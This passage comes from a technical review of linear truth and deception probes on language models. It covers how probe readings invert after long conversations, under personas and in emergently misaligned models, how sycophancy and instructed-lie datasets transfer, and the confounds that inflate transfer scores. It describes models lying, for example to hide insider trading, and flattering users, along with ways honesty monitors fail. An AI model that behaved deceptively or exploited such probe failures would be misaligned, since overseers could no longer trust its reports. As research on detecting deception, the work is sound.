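| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The probe's scores followed a similar pattern. The researchers measured the margin, which is the factual answer's score minus the non-factual answer's. The margin stayed positive through both conversations on general questions, but on questions about the conversation's topic it started positive and became negative. By the end, the probe scored the non-factual answers to those questions higher.

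A direction fitted on the empty prompt alone gave similar results. Such a direction also inverts on opposite day after only a few turns. Training on the opposite-day examples therefore made the probe work on opposite day but did little to improve its performance in the conversations.

In the four-average model, balanced training on both settings gives a probe the world-truth direction, $\mathbf{b}$, which ranks answers correctly however long the context-truth vector, $\mathbf{a}$, is. If the chakra conversation had reversed the answers in the same way as opposite day, the margin would have stayed positive. The negative margin suggests that the conversation reversed the answers along $\mathbf{b}$ itself. Balancing the training data removes only the part of the activations that opposite day reverses, and a conversation can reverse something else. This reasoning is only approximate because the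 researchers used logistic regression.

The results were fairly stable from around layers 24 to 26 onward, once factuality became readable, so the inversion does not come from an unlucky choice of layer. Model size did affect the inversion, which was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma showed little reliable change, perhaps because it makes less use of long contexts.

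CCS, the method that looks for truth without labels, did worse. The researchers kept only the 70 of 100 runs that classified general questions with at least 90% accuracy. After a conversation, many of these fell below chance even on general questions.

These results come from only a few conversations, because each one needs its own set of questions. The questions are harder to label than questions about capital cities, and the model gave non-factual answers to more than a fifth of the chakra questions before any conversation. But the probe's margin changed sign, whereas a probe that was merely unreliable on chakras would have had a margin near zero throughout.

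### Personas in the system prompt

A similar addition to the training data worked much better for von Klinski and colleagues. They started with a logistic regression trained on true and false statements in chat format, including negated ones. They then expanded the training data with questions whose system prompts required the wrong answer, such as an instruction to say "No" whatever the question. They inserted both "Yes" and "No" as the model's reply and labelled each by whether it was factually correct.

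They tested the probes on 15 personas with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Ptolemaic astronomer. Correct and false answers followed the same persona prompt, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the prompt. Every answer was in a disagreement cell, because the questions covered only facts the persona gets wrong. The table gives the average AUROC for ranking correct answers above false ones.

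| Model | Statements only | With forced-opposite questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.885 | 0.976 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.668 | 0.900 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.215 | 0.988 |

The improved probe's training data also included chemical symbols, a topic missing from the other probe's data. On Llama, a version trained without that topic still scored 0.975, so the forced-opposite questions probably account for the gain.

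Fictional personas were the hardest. On Gemma 3, the improved probe scored only 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the training text describes such worlds in so much detail that the model's facts about them become entangled with its facts about reality.

Gemma 3 27B is also the main model in the conversation experiments, so a difference between models can't explain why one reversing context was enough in one case but not the other. The type of context is a more likely reason. Persona prompts and forced-opposite prompts are both short, and the model disobeys both by answering correctly. The chakra conversation contains many turns in which the model has already agreed with the user, but no instruction to say anything false. Nobody has yet tried the forced-opposite probe at the end of such a conversation.

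A probe can also be robust to personas without training on forced-opposite questions. An earlier probe, trained on about 130,000 replies that either repeat or contradict information in the prompt, scored 0.901, 0.934 and 0.955 on the same three models. It scored higher than the forced-opposite probe on Gemma 3.

### Playing a historical figure

In June 2026, another group of researchers asked whether a model that plays a historical figure comes to represent that figure's errors as true. They trained their probe on plain statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets, without any reversing context. They then applied it to Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B while the models played 15 figures, such as Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides.

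The test statements fill all four cells. For Ada Lovelace, who died in 1852, they could look like this:

| Statement | Kind | True in reality | True according to her era |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth orbits the Sun | era-true | yes | yes |
| Bad air causes cholera | era-believed | no | yes |
| Bacteria cause cholera | era-disbelieved | yes | no |
| The Sun orbits the Earth | era-false | no | no |

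The main comparison is between era-believed and era-false statements. Both are false in reality, so adopting the persona should change their average scores equally if the figure's beliefs don't affect the probe. Let $\Delta_{EB}$ and $\Delta_{EF}$ be these changes. The researchers call $\Delta_{EB}-\Delta_{EF}$ the protection gap, because adopting the persona may keep the era's false beliefs from scoring low.

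The simplest way they induced the personas was with a system prompt describing the figure. They also used a list of up to 32 biographical questions and answers that never name the figure, fine-tuned models on replies in character, and tested Open Character Training, a more thorough method for giving a model a stable character.

Llama adopted the figure's identity in every reply the researchers judged when it was given a system prompt, and in 98.4% when it was fine-tuned. The probe's readings changed much less. On Llama, the protection gap was positive for all 15 figures with either method, but errors from the figure's era still scored close to other false statements. On Qwen, the gap was about 0.03 with a system prompt and 0.09 with fine-tuning, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

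The models' responses to being challenged also suggest a shallow change. When a user disputed their claims, the fine-tuned Llama models defended their era's errors only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for era-true statements. They often gave up the error while staying in character.

The historical personas only slightly shifted a probe trained without a reversing context, while the chakra conversation inverted a probe trained with one. Training on a reversing context therefore isn't sufficient for a stable direction, and it may not be necessary for some personas. But the persona results are reported as average shifts, not as an AUROC across the two disagreement cells. That AUROC would show directly whether the probe still ranked "Bacteria cause cholera" above "Bad air causes cholera".

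### Offset and direction when the prompt format changes

The historical-persona probe was trained on raw text, but the models played their roles in chat format, with markers for each speaker's turn. The change of format alone could alter the probe's scores.

If the chat format adds the same vector $\mathbf{v}$ to every activation, it shifts every statement's score on a probe with direction $\theta$ by $\theta\cdot\mathbf{v}$ relative to raw text. With a threshold set on raw text, the probe may then classify nearly every statement as false, but the ranking and the AUROC stay the same. The shift also cancels out of the protection gap if it is equal for era-believed and era-false statements. If the format instead changes how the activations of true and false statements differ, the probe may no longer rank them correctly.

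To find out which had happened, the researchers applied the raw-text probe to ordinary true and false statements in chat format. It scored an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56 of Llama and 0.99 at layer 24 of Qwen, compared with about 0.98 for a probe used in its own format. They conclude that the format changes the offset but not the direction, so they compare gaps between scores rather than absolute scores.

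For Llama, this conclusion depends on the layer. At layers 24 to 30, the old direction performed at chance on the same test. Some of the published Llama results, including the breakdown by kind of statement, come from layer 30 and deserve less weight than those from layer 56. The test also used no persona, so playing a role might still change the direction.

Results from von Klinski and colleagues show how easily one could mistake the format's effect for an effect of the persona. Their raw-text probe, at layer 18 of Llama, scored 0.607 under persona prompts. It scored only 0.766 when the ordinary assistant prompt preceded the same answers, so the personas caused only part of its poor performance. Reading the token that closes the model's turn, instead of the last token of the answer, raised the score under persona prompts to 0.898.

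### Models fine-tuned into broad misbehaviour

The historical-persona researchers compared role-play with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on bad data from a narrow domain makes it misbehave much more broadly. They mainly used models fine-tuned on bad medical advice. They applied truth probes to false statements in 13 categories, including denials of historical atrocities, conspiracy theories and simple factual errors.

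Denials of atrocities moved most in all three models. With the original model's probe, they moved about half the distance from false to true (0.48 to 0.53). With a probe refitted to each misaligned model, they moved less (0.16 to 0.41), and simple factual errors moved by 0.08 or less in either direction. The original and refitted probes can disagree in this way for the same reasons as in Jayabahu's game.

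Even the smaller misalignment figures exceed the protection gaps for prompted personas on Qwen, although the two measures differ slightly because only the protection gap subtracts the change in a set of control statements. The amount of fine-tuning could also matter, so the researchers trained a character and a misaligned model on equal numbers of examples. With 7,049 examples, the shift on Llama was 0.17 for the character and 0.44 for the misaligned model. With 4,000 examples on Qwen, both shifts were near zero.

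Open Character Training gave intermediate results. Llama models trained this way defended 62% of their era's errors. The protection gap was 0.20 with a refitted probe but only 0.04 with the original probe, whose scale also came from the original model. When the researchers kept the original probe's direction but used the new model to recalculate which scores count as 0 and 1, the gap rose to 0.39. The low figure was therefore mostly due to calibration, and the original direction still detected the change.

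### Belief, role or plausibility

A probe's reading may change for at least three reasons. The model may have changed its assessment of the claim, it may be representing what its current role would say, or the probe may be responding to something else, such as how plausible the text is in context.

Plausibility is an obvious possible explanation, because non-factual answers are likely after a long conversation about chakras. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this and two related possibilities, each time favoring the wrong answer. In the likelihood test, earlier rounds of a quiz reward wrong answers until another wrong answer is always more probable. In the belief test, the model plays someone who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 but may answer either way. In the compliance test, only the wrong answer uses the type of bracket that the prompt asks for. The table shows the AUROCs of the probe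 trained only on statements.

| What favours the wrong answer | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.999 |
| The character's belief | 0.791 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Compliance with the format | 0.105 | 0.035 | 0.044 |

Likelihood had little effect on this probe, but compliance had a strong effect. On Gemma 3 the probe also tracked the character's private belief completely, while on Gemma 4 that belief had no effect, so what a probe tracks besides truth can differ between models of the same family. The forced-opposite probe scored at least 0.988 on every test, which supports the diagnosis. However, these tests can't cover every confounder. On Gemma 4, another probe scored at least 0.99 on all three tests but only 0.171 under the persona prompts.

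The conversation experiments are the best evidence for the role explanation. When the researchers had two copies of a model argue over whether they were conscious, the readings flipped back and forth as the model took each side. A script written by a different model had much the same effect as a conversation the model wrote itself. After the chakra conversation, one further exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers brought the readings part of the way back, and a lasting change of assessment wouldn't reverse so quickly.

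Stories had much less effect, and the readings hardly changed after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. Mentioning a falsehood at length is therefore not enough to change them. But this result doesn't rule out that the readings track likelihood, because a model may still be likely to answer factually after telling a story.

One possible reason for a model to represent truth in terms of roles is that it can infer which kind of writer it is imitating. Joshi et al. (2024) hypothesise that it can do this because truthful and untruthful writers form groups whose texts share recognisable features. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the directions for traits such as assertiveness also depend on the active persona, as does how well probes work.

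The results for historical figures are harder to reconcile with the role explanation, since the models adopted those roles almost completely and the readings barely moved. The position of the statements may matter a great deal. As von Klinski and colleagues point out, the historical-persona researchers put the statements in the user's turn, so the model wasn't asserting them, whereas the answers in the conversation experiments were in the model's own turn. Scoring the same statements in both positions would show whether this explains the different results.

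The historical-persona researchers also checked whether their truth probe was only detecting what people of the era believed. They trained a second probe to separate era-believed statements from era-false ones, and it reached 95.2% accuracy. The cosine between its direction and the truth probe's was −0.003, well within the range for two random directions (about 0.023). In the four-average model, the second probe's direction is $\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{d}$, where $\mathbf{d}$ is the agreement vector, and a truth probe along $\mathbf{b}$ should be perpendicular to it.

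This makes it unlikely that the protection gap comes from the truth probe detecting era-typical claims. It is weaker evidence about the role, because old theories and mere errors differ in topic and wording, and the second probe may have learned those differences instead of what the figure would endorse.

Control prompts test the role's effect more directly. On Llama, 32 biographical answers about the right figure produced a protection gap of 0.88. Answers about other figures produced a gap of 0.67, and encyclopaedia facts about unrelated subjects produced one of about 0.33. Most of the gap therefore didn't depend on using the right figure, although these results come from layer 30, which is less reliable. On Qwen, only answers about the right figure produced a positive gap.

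A changed assessment is most plausible for the misaligned models, because their probe readings moved furthest and they often defended their false claims and reasoned from them. But they also defended simple factual errors at high rates, even though the probe's readings for those errors had hardly moved. They may therefore have defended their false claims partly out of a general tendency to stand by earlier statements.

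A steering experiment suggests that a reversed score after the chakra conversation may not reflect a change in the model's assessment. The researchers found a direction, just before the answer, that made the model say "yes" more often when added with an empty prompt. Adding the same direction after the chakra conversation made the model say "no" more often. After the consciousness conversation, the effect was more consistent with the original one. Because a direction's effect on the model's answers can reverse in some contexts, a probe's score along such a direction may no longer mean what it meant in training.

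## Fictional statements, flattery and requested falsehoods

Most of the experiments so far vary one kind of context at a time. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the others. The datasets include claims about fictional worlds, answers in which a model gives in to a user, and statements that follow a request to be dishonest. They conclude that language models contain truth directions of every degree of generality, from those that work on one kind of statement to those that work on all kinds.

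### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Five of the datasets contain plain statements, one for each kind of truth:

- **Definitional:** a triangle has three sides.
- **Empirical:** water boils at 100°C at sea level.
- **Logical:** if $a=b$ and $b=c$, then $a=c$.
- **Fictional:** Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor.
- **Ethical:** a verdict on whether an action is wrong.

For the first four kinds, a user asks for a fact and the researchers insert a true or false claim as the model's reply. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, wrote the true claims and then altered each to make it false.

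The sycophancy dataset uses the model's own answers to multiple-choice science questions. After the model answers a question, Ying and colleagues ask it again, adding a biography of a supposed expert who names an answer. Suppose the model first answers A. If the expert says D and the model switches to D, its reply counts as a lie. If the expert says A and the model repeats A, its reply counts as honest.

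For the requested falsehoods, the user tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, and the researchers insert true and false statements as replies. They count the true statements as lies because these go against the user's request. The last three datasets contain replies in which the model lies or stays honest in pursuit of a goal, such as hiding insider trading.

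The main probes are logistic regressions on Llama 3.3 70B's layer 33 activations, averaged over the reply. The table gives the main AUROCs for distinguishing honest from dishonest replies.

| Trained on | Five kinds of truth | Sycophancy | Requested falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the five kinds | high (0.99 from definitional to empirical) | about 0.55 | about 0.55 |
| Sycophancy | low (0.60 on definitional) | above 0.95 | – |
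| Requested falsehoods | about 0.28 | – | above 0.95 |
| All datasets together | high | high | high |

The strong transfer among the five kinds is probably slightly inflated, because Ying and colleagues chose the layer and probe type by how well probes transferred among these same datasets. The statements are also about equally easy. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* varies difficulty and reports that transfer gets much worse when checking a statement takes several steps, such as counting how many of five cities are in Germany.

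The false statements may also share negation as a cue. Gemini made some of them by inserting "not" or "no", as in "Peter Pan cannot fly", and the method produces no true negated statements to balance them. A probe could gain some accuracy by treating negation as a sign of falsehood, and this would work across four of the five kinds. Negation can't explain all of the transfer, because "This is not wrong" can be either true or false in the ethical dataset, and probes transferred well there too.

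### When a true statement counts as a lie

The score of 0.28 makes the probe look as if it has learned something close to the opposite of truth, partly because of the labels. In the requested falsehoods, the honest replies are the false statements, so the probe learned to give false statements high scores. The five kinds use the usual labels, under which true statements should score high.

Relabeling the requested falsehoods by world truth reverses the labels, so retraining the probe reverses its ranking. Its AUROC on the five kinds becomes $1-0.28=0.72$, as with the two complementary scores in the secret-bit game. A probe for world truth trained on requested falsehoods therefore transfers moderately well to plain statements.

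This is a held-out-cell test. The request for dishonesty reverses which statements fit the context, so the requested falsehoods fall in the disagreement cells and the plain statements fall in the agreement cells. With the original labels, a probe that tracked only compliance with the context would have scored 1 on the plain statements, and a probe that tracked only world truth would have scored 0. The actual score is closer to 0.

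For probes trained on plain statements and tested on requested falsehoods, the same correction turns 0.55 into 0.45, so they are near chance whichever label we use. The four-average model predicts equal scores in the two directions, so the difference between 0.72 and 0.45 must come from something it leaves out. The scatter may be unequal, or the topics may matter, since the statements in the two datasets come from different sources.

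On the same Llama model, the statement-trained probe of von Klinski and colleagues worked well with personas but failed when only the wrong answer fit a requested format. When a model is asked to be dishonest, the false statement is also the one that follows the instructions, which may be why transfer is so much worse here than with personas.

As in the persona tests, the prompt for the requested falsehoods is the same for every statement, so a probe can't succeed by recognising it. By contrast, *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs (2026)* reports that probes trained on instructed deception detected the instruction, not whether the deception succeeded. Jayabahu found that such probes could distinguish honest from deceptive instructions even on inserted replies that didn't state the secret bit.

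### What sycophantic replies have in common

Both the honest and the sycophantic replies repeat the expert's answer. The reply is therefore always true according to the user, but it doesn't always match the model's first answer. This corresponds to training only on statements that are true in the story, where a statement is false exactly when the two sources conflict. A probe trained on this dataset can succeed by detecting whether the user and the model disagree.

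In the four-average model, such a probe has the direction $\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{d}$ and a probe trained on plain statements has the direction $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}$, so they share only the world-truth part, $\mathbf{b}$. Scores on the dataset of above 0.95 for a probe trained on it and about 0.55 for one trained on plain statements would follow if most of the difference between honest and sycophantic replies lay along the agreement vector, $\mathbf{d}$.

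Some of the switches may also be sincere. Llama gave in on only 8.5% of the questions, and more often when it was less confident. When a model is unsure, a claim from a supposed professor of physics gives it some reason to change its answer. If it changes its answer for that reason, a truth probe that scores the new answer as true isn't making a mistake. But uncertainty is unlikely to explain all the switches. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only questions on which the model had put more than half its probability on its first answer, and when they kept only questions it had first answered correctly.

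### What the score on fiction proves

Probes trained on other kinds of truth also did well on fictional statements, but the dataset can't show that they track truth in context, because the claim about Frodo has no opposing world truth. Most people would read the claim as shorthand for what happens in *The Lord of the Rings*, which makes it a fact about a real book. On this reading, all the fictional statements belong in the agreement cells.

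A stricter reader might say that every claim about Frodo is false in reality because he doesn't exist. A high score would then rule out a probe that tracks only literal world truth. But the dataset would still contain no statement that is true in reality and false in the fiction, so it couldn't show which kind of truth the probe tracks when the two conflict. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* uses a third labelling, in which claims from well-known fiction are neither true nor false.

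The prompt doesn't contain a story either, so the model has to recall Frodo's journey from training, much as it recalls the capital of France. Good transfer from empirical to fictional statements may therefore only mean that the two kinds of recall look alike.

Alternative history would be a better test. In Philip Roth's novel *The Plot Against America*, Charles Lindbergh wins the 1940 US presidential election, which Franklin Roosevelt won in reality. After a prompt that names the novel, "Lindbergh won the 1940 election" is true in context and false in the world, and "Roosevelt won the 1940 election" is the reverse. A few hundred such pairs would fill the two cells where context truth and world truth disagree.

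### Why the ordinary cosine misleads

For most pairs of datasets, the ordinary cosine between the two probes' directions was close to zero, even when the probes transferred almost perfectly. The activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary appreciably along fewer than 200. A probe's weights in the other dimensions hardly affect its scores but count fully in the cosine.

The Mahalanobis cosine weights each dimension by how much the test data vary along it. For probe directions $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ and a test set with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, it is

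$$\cos_\Sigma(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\frac{\theta_1^\top\Sigma\,\theta_2}{\sqrt{\theta_1^\top\Sigma\,\theta_1}\,\sqrt{\theta_2^\top\Sigma\,\theta_2}}.$$

The Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the scores that two probes give to the same test examples, because its numerator is the covariance of those scores and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations.

Two probes can be almost perpendicular and still rank the test examples in nearly the same order. For example, the directions $(1,3,0)$ and $(1,0,3)$ have an ordinary cosine of 0.1. If the test data have variance 100 in the first dimension and 1 in the other two, the Mahalanobis cosine is $100/109\approx0.92$.

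To explain how well probes transfer from one dataset to another, Ying and colleagues calculated this correlation on the second dataset, between the transferred probe and a probe trained on that dataset. A linear fit using the correlation explained 98% of the variation in AUROC ($R^2=0.98$), compared with 56% using the ordinary cosine.

*Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) explains why the relationship is nearly linear. A probe trained on the target dataset separates true from false statements so well that its scores are almost equivalent to the labels. If the transferred probe's average scores for true and false statements are $s$ standard deviations apart, its correlation with balanced labels is $s/\sqrt{4+s^2}$, and its AUROC is $\Phi(s/\sqrt2)$. Both curves are S-shaped, and their bends nearly cancel when one is plotted against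 the other. At $s=0.5$ the correlation is 0.24 and the AUROC is 0.64, and at $s=2$ they are 0.71 and 0.92.

The relationship held for other layers, two other models, and concepts such as a writer's gender. Its $R^2$ was at least 0.93 every time, whereas the $R^2$ for the ordinary cosine fell as low as 0.06. The relationship was weaker for difference-in-means probes (0.79), which don't adjust for the scatter. The method is better for explaining transfer than for forecasting it, because training the second probe requires labelled examples from the target dataset, and the first probe can be tested directly on those.

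### One direction for every dataset

The probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each one as the best single-dataset probe. Ying and colleagues infer that a general truth direction exists, and that training on one kind of truth fails to find it. The first part of their reasoning is sound. The negation experiments had already shown that poor transfer between two datasets doesn't rule out a shared direction.

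Joint training is weaker evidence that a shared direction exists, partly because of how the examples are labelled. The joint probe has to rank true above false on plain statements, but false above true on requested falsehoods. This amounts to mixed fitting for context truth, which favours $\mathbf{a}$, the part that changes with the request, and penalises $\mathbf{b}$, the part that carries world truth. The resulting direction may be general for honesty as these researchers define it, but detecting false statements would require relabelling the requested falsehoods first.

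A joint probe can also succeed when the datasets share no truth direction. Suppose each of ten datasets has its own truth direction, perpendicular to the other nine, with true and false examples 10 standard deviations apart. The sum of the ten directions separates true from false examples in every dataset by $10/\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of about 0.99.

A stronger test would leave one dataset out of the joint training and score the probe on it. If the probe were only a sum of unrelated directions, it would score at chance on that dataset. Ying and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on more than 40 datasets gave robust transfer to new tasks, which suggests that some structure is shared. But they warn that a broadly trained probe may still miss a new kind of deception.

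### Erasing truth in two stages

Ying and colleagues looked for general and specific directions with a procedure they call Stratified INLP (INLP stands for iterative nullspace projection):

1. Train a probe on all the datasets together, and remove its direction $\mathbf{v}$ (scaled to length 1) from every activation by subtracting $(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{v})\mathbf{v}$ from $\mathbf{x}$. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until there are five perpendicular directions. Then do the same for groups of related datasets.
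2. Within what remains, train probes on each dataset separately.

Across all the datasets, the first joint direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. The later joint directions also did well. The second-stage directions usually worked on their own dataset but were near chance on the others.

Finding several general directions in a row means that either the datasets share something, or each has several directions of its own that can form new sums. If each dataset had only one direction, perpendicular to the rest, removing the first joint direction would leave no direction in their span that ranked every dataset correctly. The second stage found several directions for each dataset, so both explanations remain possible. Some of these dataset-specific directions may also reflect quirks of how Gemini wrote false claims about one subject.

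A second erasure method, LEACE, removes all linear information about one kind of truth. After Ying and colleagues erased one kind, new probes still worked on the kinds they were trained on, but each transferred to some kinds and failed on others. This is better evidence for partly shared directions, because neither a single universal direction nor a set of unrelated ones would produce such mixed results. A simple model of the transfer scores gave most weight to directions shared by three to six datasets. However, the model assumes that shared directions can only improve transfer, so it can't represent a reversal like the 0.28.

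### Sycophancy before and after post-training

Chat models are base models, which learn only to predict text, that have been trained further as assistants. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements detected sycophantic replies better in the base models than in the chat models. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base model and 0.62 in the chat model for Llama 3.3 70B, and 0.74 and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. The smallest Llama showed the same pattern.

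In two Qwen models, the difference appeared only when Ying and colleagues penalised large probe weights more heavily. They suggest that post-training moves the representation of sycophancy away from those of other kinds of falsehood, which might help explain why chat models flatter users more. The comparison can't establish this causal order, because learning to please users might equally change both the behaviour and the representation. Even in the base models, the transfer was too weak for a useful detector.

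*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway (2026)* finds more overlap between sycophancy and lying. In twelve models, 40% to 87% of the attention heads that mattered most for one also mattered most for the other. The paper attributes the low similarity between Ying and colleagues' probes to overfitting. It argues that trained probes pick up details of each task, while differences in means keep what the tasks share. But one head can write several directions, so shared heads don't guarantee that a truth probe will transfer. A direct test would be to build a difference-in-means probe from plain statements and apply it to the sycophantic replies.

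### Directions that the model doesn't use

Ying and colleagues define truth directions by what they encode, whether or not the model uses them. By that definition, even a sum of unrelated directions counts as a general truth direction. People who hope to change a model's behaviour also need to know whether the direction affects that behaviour.

They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 factual questions, comparing the probability of the right answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along the dataset-specific directions raised the ratio of right-answer to wrong-answer probability by about 5% on average. Steering along the general direction lowered it by about 7%, because it made both answers more likely but increased the wrong answer's probability by a larger factor. Steering along the sycophancy direction lowered the ratio even more.

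These effects are small, and comparing them with the effects of random directions would show how much of them is specific to truth. The questions also favour directions from factual datasets, whereas the general direction mixes in sycophancy. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output. Their results fit this explanation but don't rule out a general direction that influences the output in other situations, such as when a user insists on a wrong answer.

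Only part of a probe's direction may affect behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analysed the TTPD probe of Bürger and colleagues on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model was prompted to judge factual statements incorrectly, a setting taken from *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few learned features, and ranked the features by alignment with the probe and separately by influence on the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

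When Tiwari and colleagues removed features that ranked high on both lists, 13% to 27% of the answers changed, depending on how many features they removed. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe's list changed about 6%, and removing random ones changed about 1%. When they ranked features on half the data and removed them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%, so the contrast is less sharp than the main result suggests. The shared features also did not control honesty itself. In one set of 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and did not make the model more accurate.

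## Wording, shared facts and other causes of a misleading transfer score

A held-out score can be high or low for reasons unrelated to how a model represents truth. Some come from the dataset and others from the experimenter's choices, and most are easy to check for.

### What wording alone predicts

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measures how accurately a decoder can tell true statements from false ones without a language model. The decoder's only input is which short runs of words and characters a statement contains. It trains on the same dataset as the truth probe, and its accuracy on the new dataset is the wording floor. Garg chooses the type of decoder using examples set aside from the training data, then scores it once on the new dataset.

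The table compares this floor with the accuracies that Marks and Tegmark published for their difference-in-means probes. Chance is 0.50.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | LLaMA-2-13B probe | LLaMA-2-70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and their negations | negated Spanish translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
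| Cities | negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The first two transfers pass the audit. With a floor of 0.49, the probe's score of 0.97 covers $(0.97-0.49)/(1-0.49)$, or 94%, of the distance from the floor to a perfect score. What the decoder learned from number words did not help it with Spanish vocabulary, so the probes must have used something else in the activations.

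The floor of 0.00 comes from the number words. In the "larger than" dataset, a statement ending in "than ninety-eight" is almost always false, and a decoder that learns such rules scores 0.99 on new statements from that dataset. In the "smaller than" dataset, the same rules give the wrong answer every time. A probe that tracks the size of the numbers would score about the same as the 13-billion-parameter model's 0.07, so that score could have arisen without a truth direction that reverses between the two kinds of comparison. The larger model's probe doesn't simply follow the number words, but at 0.55 it hardly works as a truth probe either.

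A better dataset would compare each number with its neighbours. "Sixty-one is larger than sixty" is true and "Sixty-one is larger than sixty-two" is false, so a probe could no longer predict the label from "sixty-one" at the start of a sentence.

Passing this check rules out only cues that the decoder can learn. Garg notes that a stronger decoder could raise the floors. No decoder of this kind would detect the association between Paris and France, which a language model learns from other text. But the check is easy to run because it needs only the statements and their labels. It could show, for example, how much of the transfer among Ying and colleagues' five kinds of truth comes from the "not" in some of their false statements.

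### Facts that appear in both training and test data

The floor of 0.35 for negated cities has a different cause. Every city-country pair in the affirmative dataset appears again in the negated one with the opposite label. The decoder had memorised some of these pairs, so it gave them the wrong label in the negated dataset.

Marks had the same problem in his exclusive-or experiments. He pooled about 1,500 statements about cities with their negations, trained probes on a random 80% and tested them on the rest. In the copy of LLaMA-2-13B with shuffled weights, some probes scored below 50%, which shouldn't happen on a large random sample from the training distribution. Marks concluded that the split had made the training and test labels depend on each other.

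Suppose a random split of a four-fact dataset puts one version of each fact in the training set and the other in the test set, and a probe memorises only which city and country went with which label.

| Training statement | Label | Test statement | Label | Guess from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | Paris is not in France | false | true |
| Rome is not in Italy | false | Rome is in Italy | true | false |
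| Tokyo is in Peru | false | Tokyo is not in Peru | true | false |
| Cairo is not in Spain | true | Cairo is in Spain | false | true |

The training and test sets each have equal numbers of true and false statements, and equal numbers of affirmative and negated ones, yet the probe gets every test statement wrong. In an 80/20 split, about 80% of the test statements have their other version in training. A probe that only memorised would get those wrong and guess on the rest, so its accuracy would be about 10%.

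Splitting the data by fact prevents memorized facts from raising the transfer score. If both versions of the Paris and Tokyo facts are in the training set, the Rome and Cairo facts are new to the probe, so relying on memory would give 50% accuracy. For a held-out-cell test, the probe would be trained on the affirmative statements about Paris and Tokyo and tested on the negated statements about Rome and Cairo.

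Single words can cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose ten statements mention India and five of them are true. If the training set contains all five true ones and three false ones, the two remaining statements are both false. A probe that associates India with truth will get them wrong. Larger datasets reduce this effect, and so does balancing the labels for each country within the training set.

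Facts shared between training and testing can also raise a score. If the target is world truth and only the prompt changes, "Paris is in France" has the same label in both sets, so a probe can get it right by memorising the label. In general, a probe that has memorised facts in ordinary contexts behaves like one that tracks world truth, so it appears robust to a reversing prompt and inverted on negations.

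In the published transfer from cities to negated cities, both datasets contain the same facts. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.37, close to the 0.35 from wording alone. It is unclear how much of that failure comes from memorised pairs. But memory can't explain every reversal under negation, because Bürger and colleagues' polarity-sensitive direction ranked negated statements almost perfectly backwards on topics absent from training.

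### A shifted threshold or a failed ranking

A probe's accuracy can collapse even if it still ranks statements correctly. Suppose true statements score +2 on average and false ones −2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the probe calls every score above 0 true. The table shows the effect of different changes of context, with equal numbers of true and false statements.

| Effect of the new context | Average true score | Average false score | Accuracy | AUROC |
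|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | −2 | 97.7% | 0.998 |
| Lowers every score by 2 | 0 | −4 | 75.0% | 0.998 |
| Lowers every score by 5 | −3 | −7 | 50.1% | 0.998 |
| Removes the difference | 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 0.500 |
| Reverses the difference | −2 | 2 | 2.3% | 0.002 |

The third and fourth rows have almost the same accuracy, but the direction fails only in the fourth. Switching from raw text to chat format can cause a shift like the one in the third row.

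Computing the AUROC within the new context distinguishes the two. Pooling contexts reintroduces the problem, because the AUROC then also compares true statements in the shifted context with false ones from the original context. If we pool the first and third rows, the AUROC falls to 0.81 even though the ranking within each context is nearly perfect. Another check is to freeze the direction and refit only the constant $b$ on a few labelled examples from the new context, so that any recovery comes from the threshold.

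A shift that preserves the order of the scores can't push accuracy below 50% when the classes are balanced and their scores have the same spread. At worst, the probe gives every statement the same label and gets half of them right. About half of Levinstein and Herrmann's negated facts were true, and probe accuracy on them was 37% to 41%. A moved threshold alone can't explain accuracies that low, so the ranking probably reversed for some statements.

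### Choosing the layer and matching the sample size

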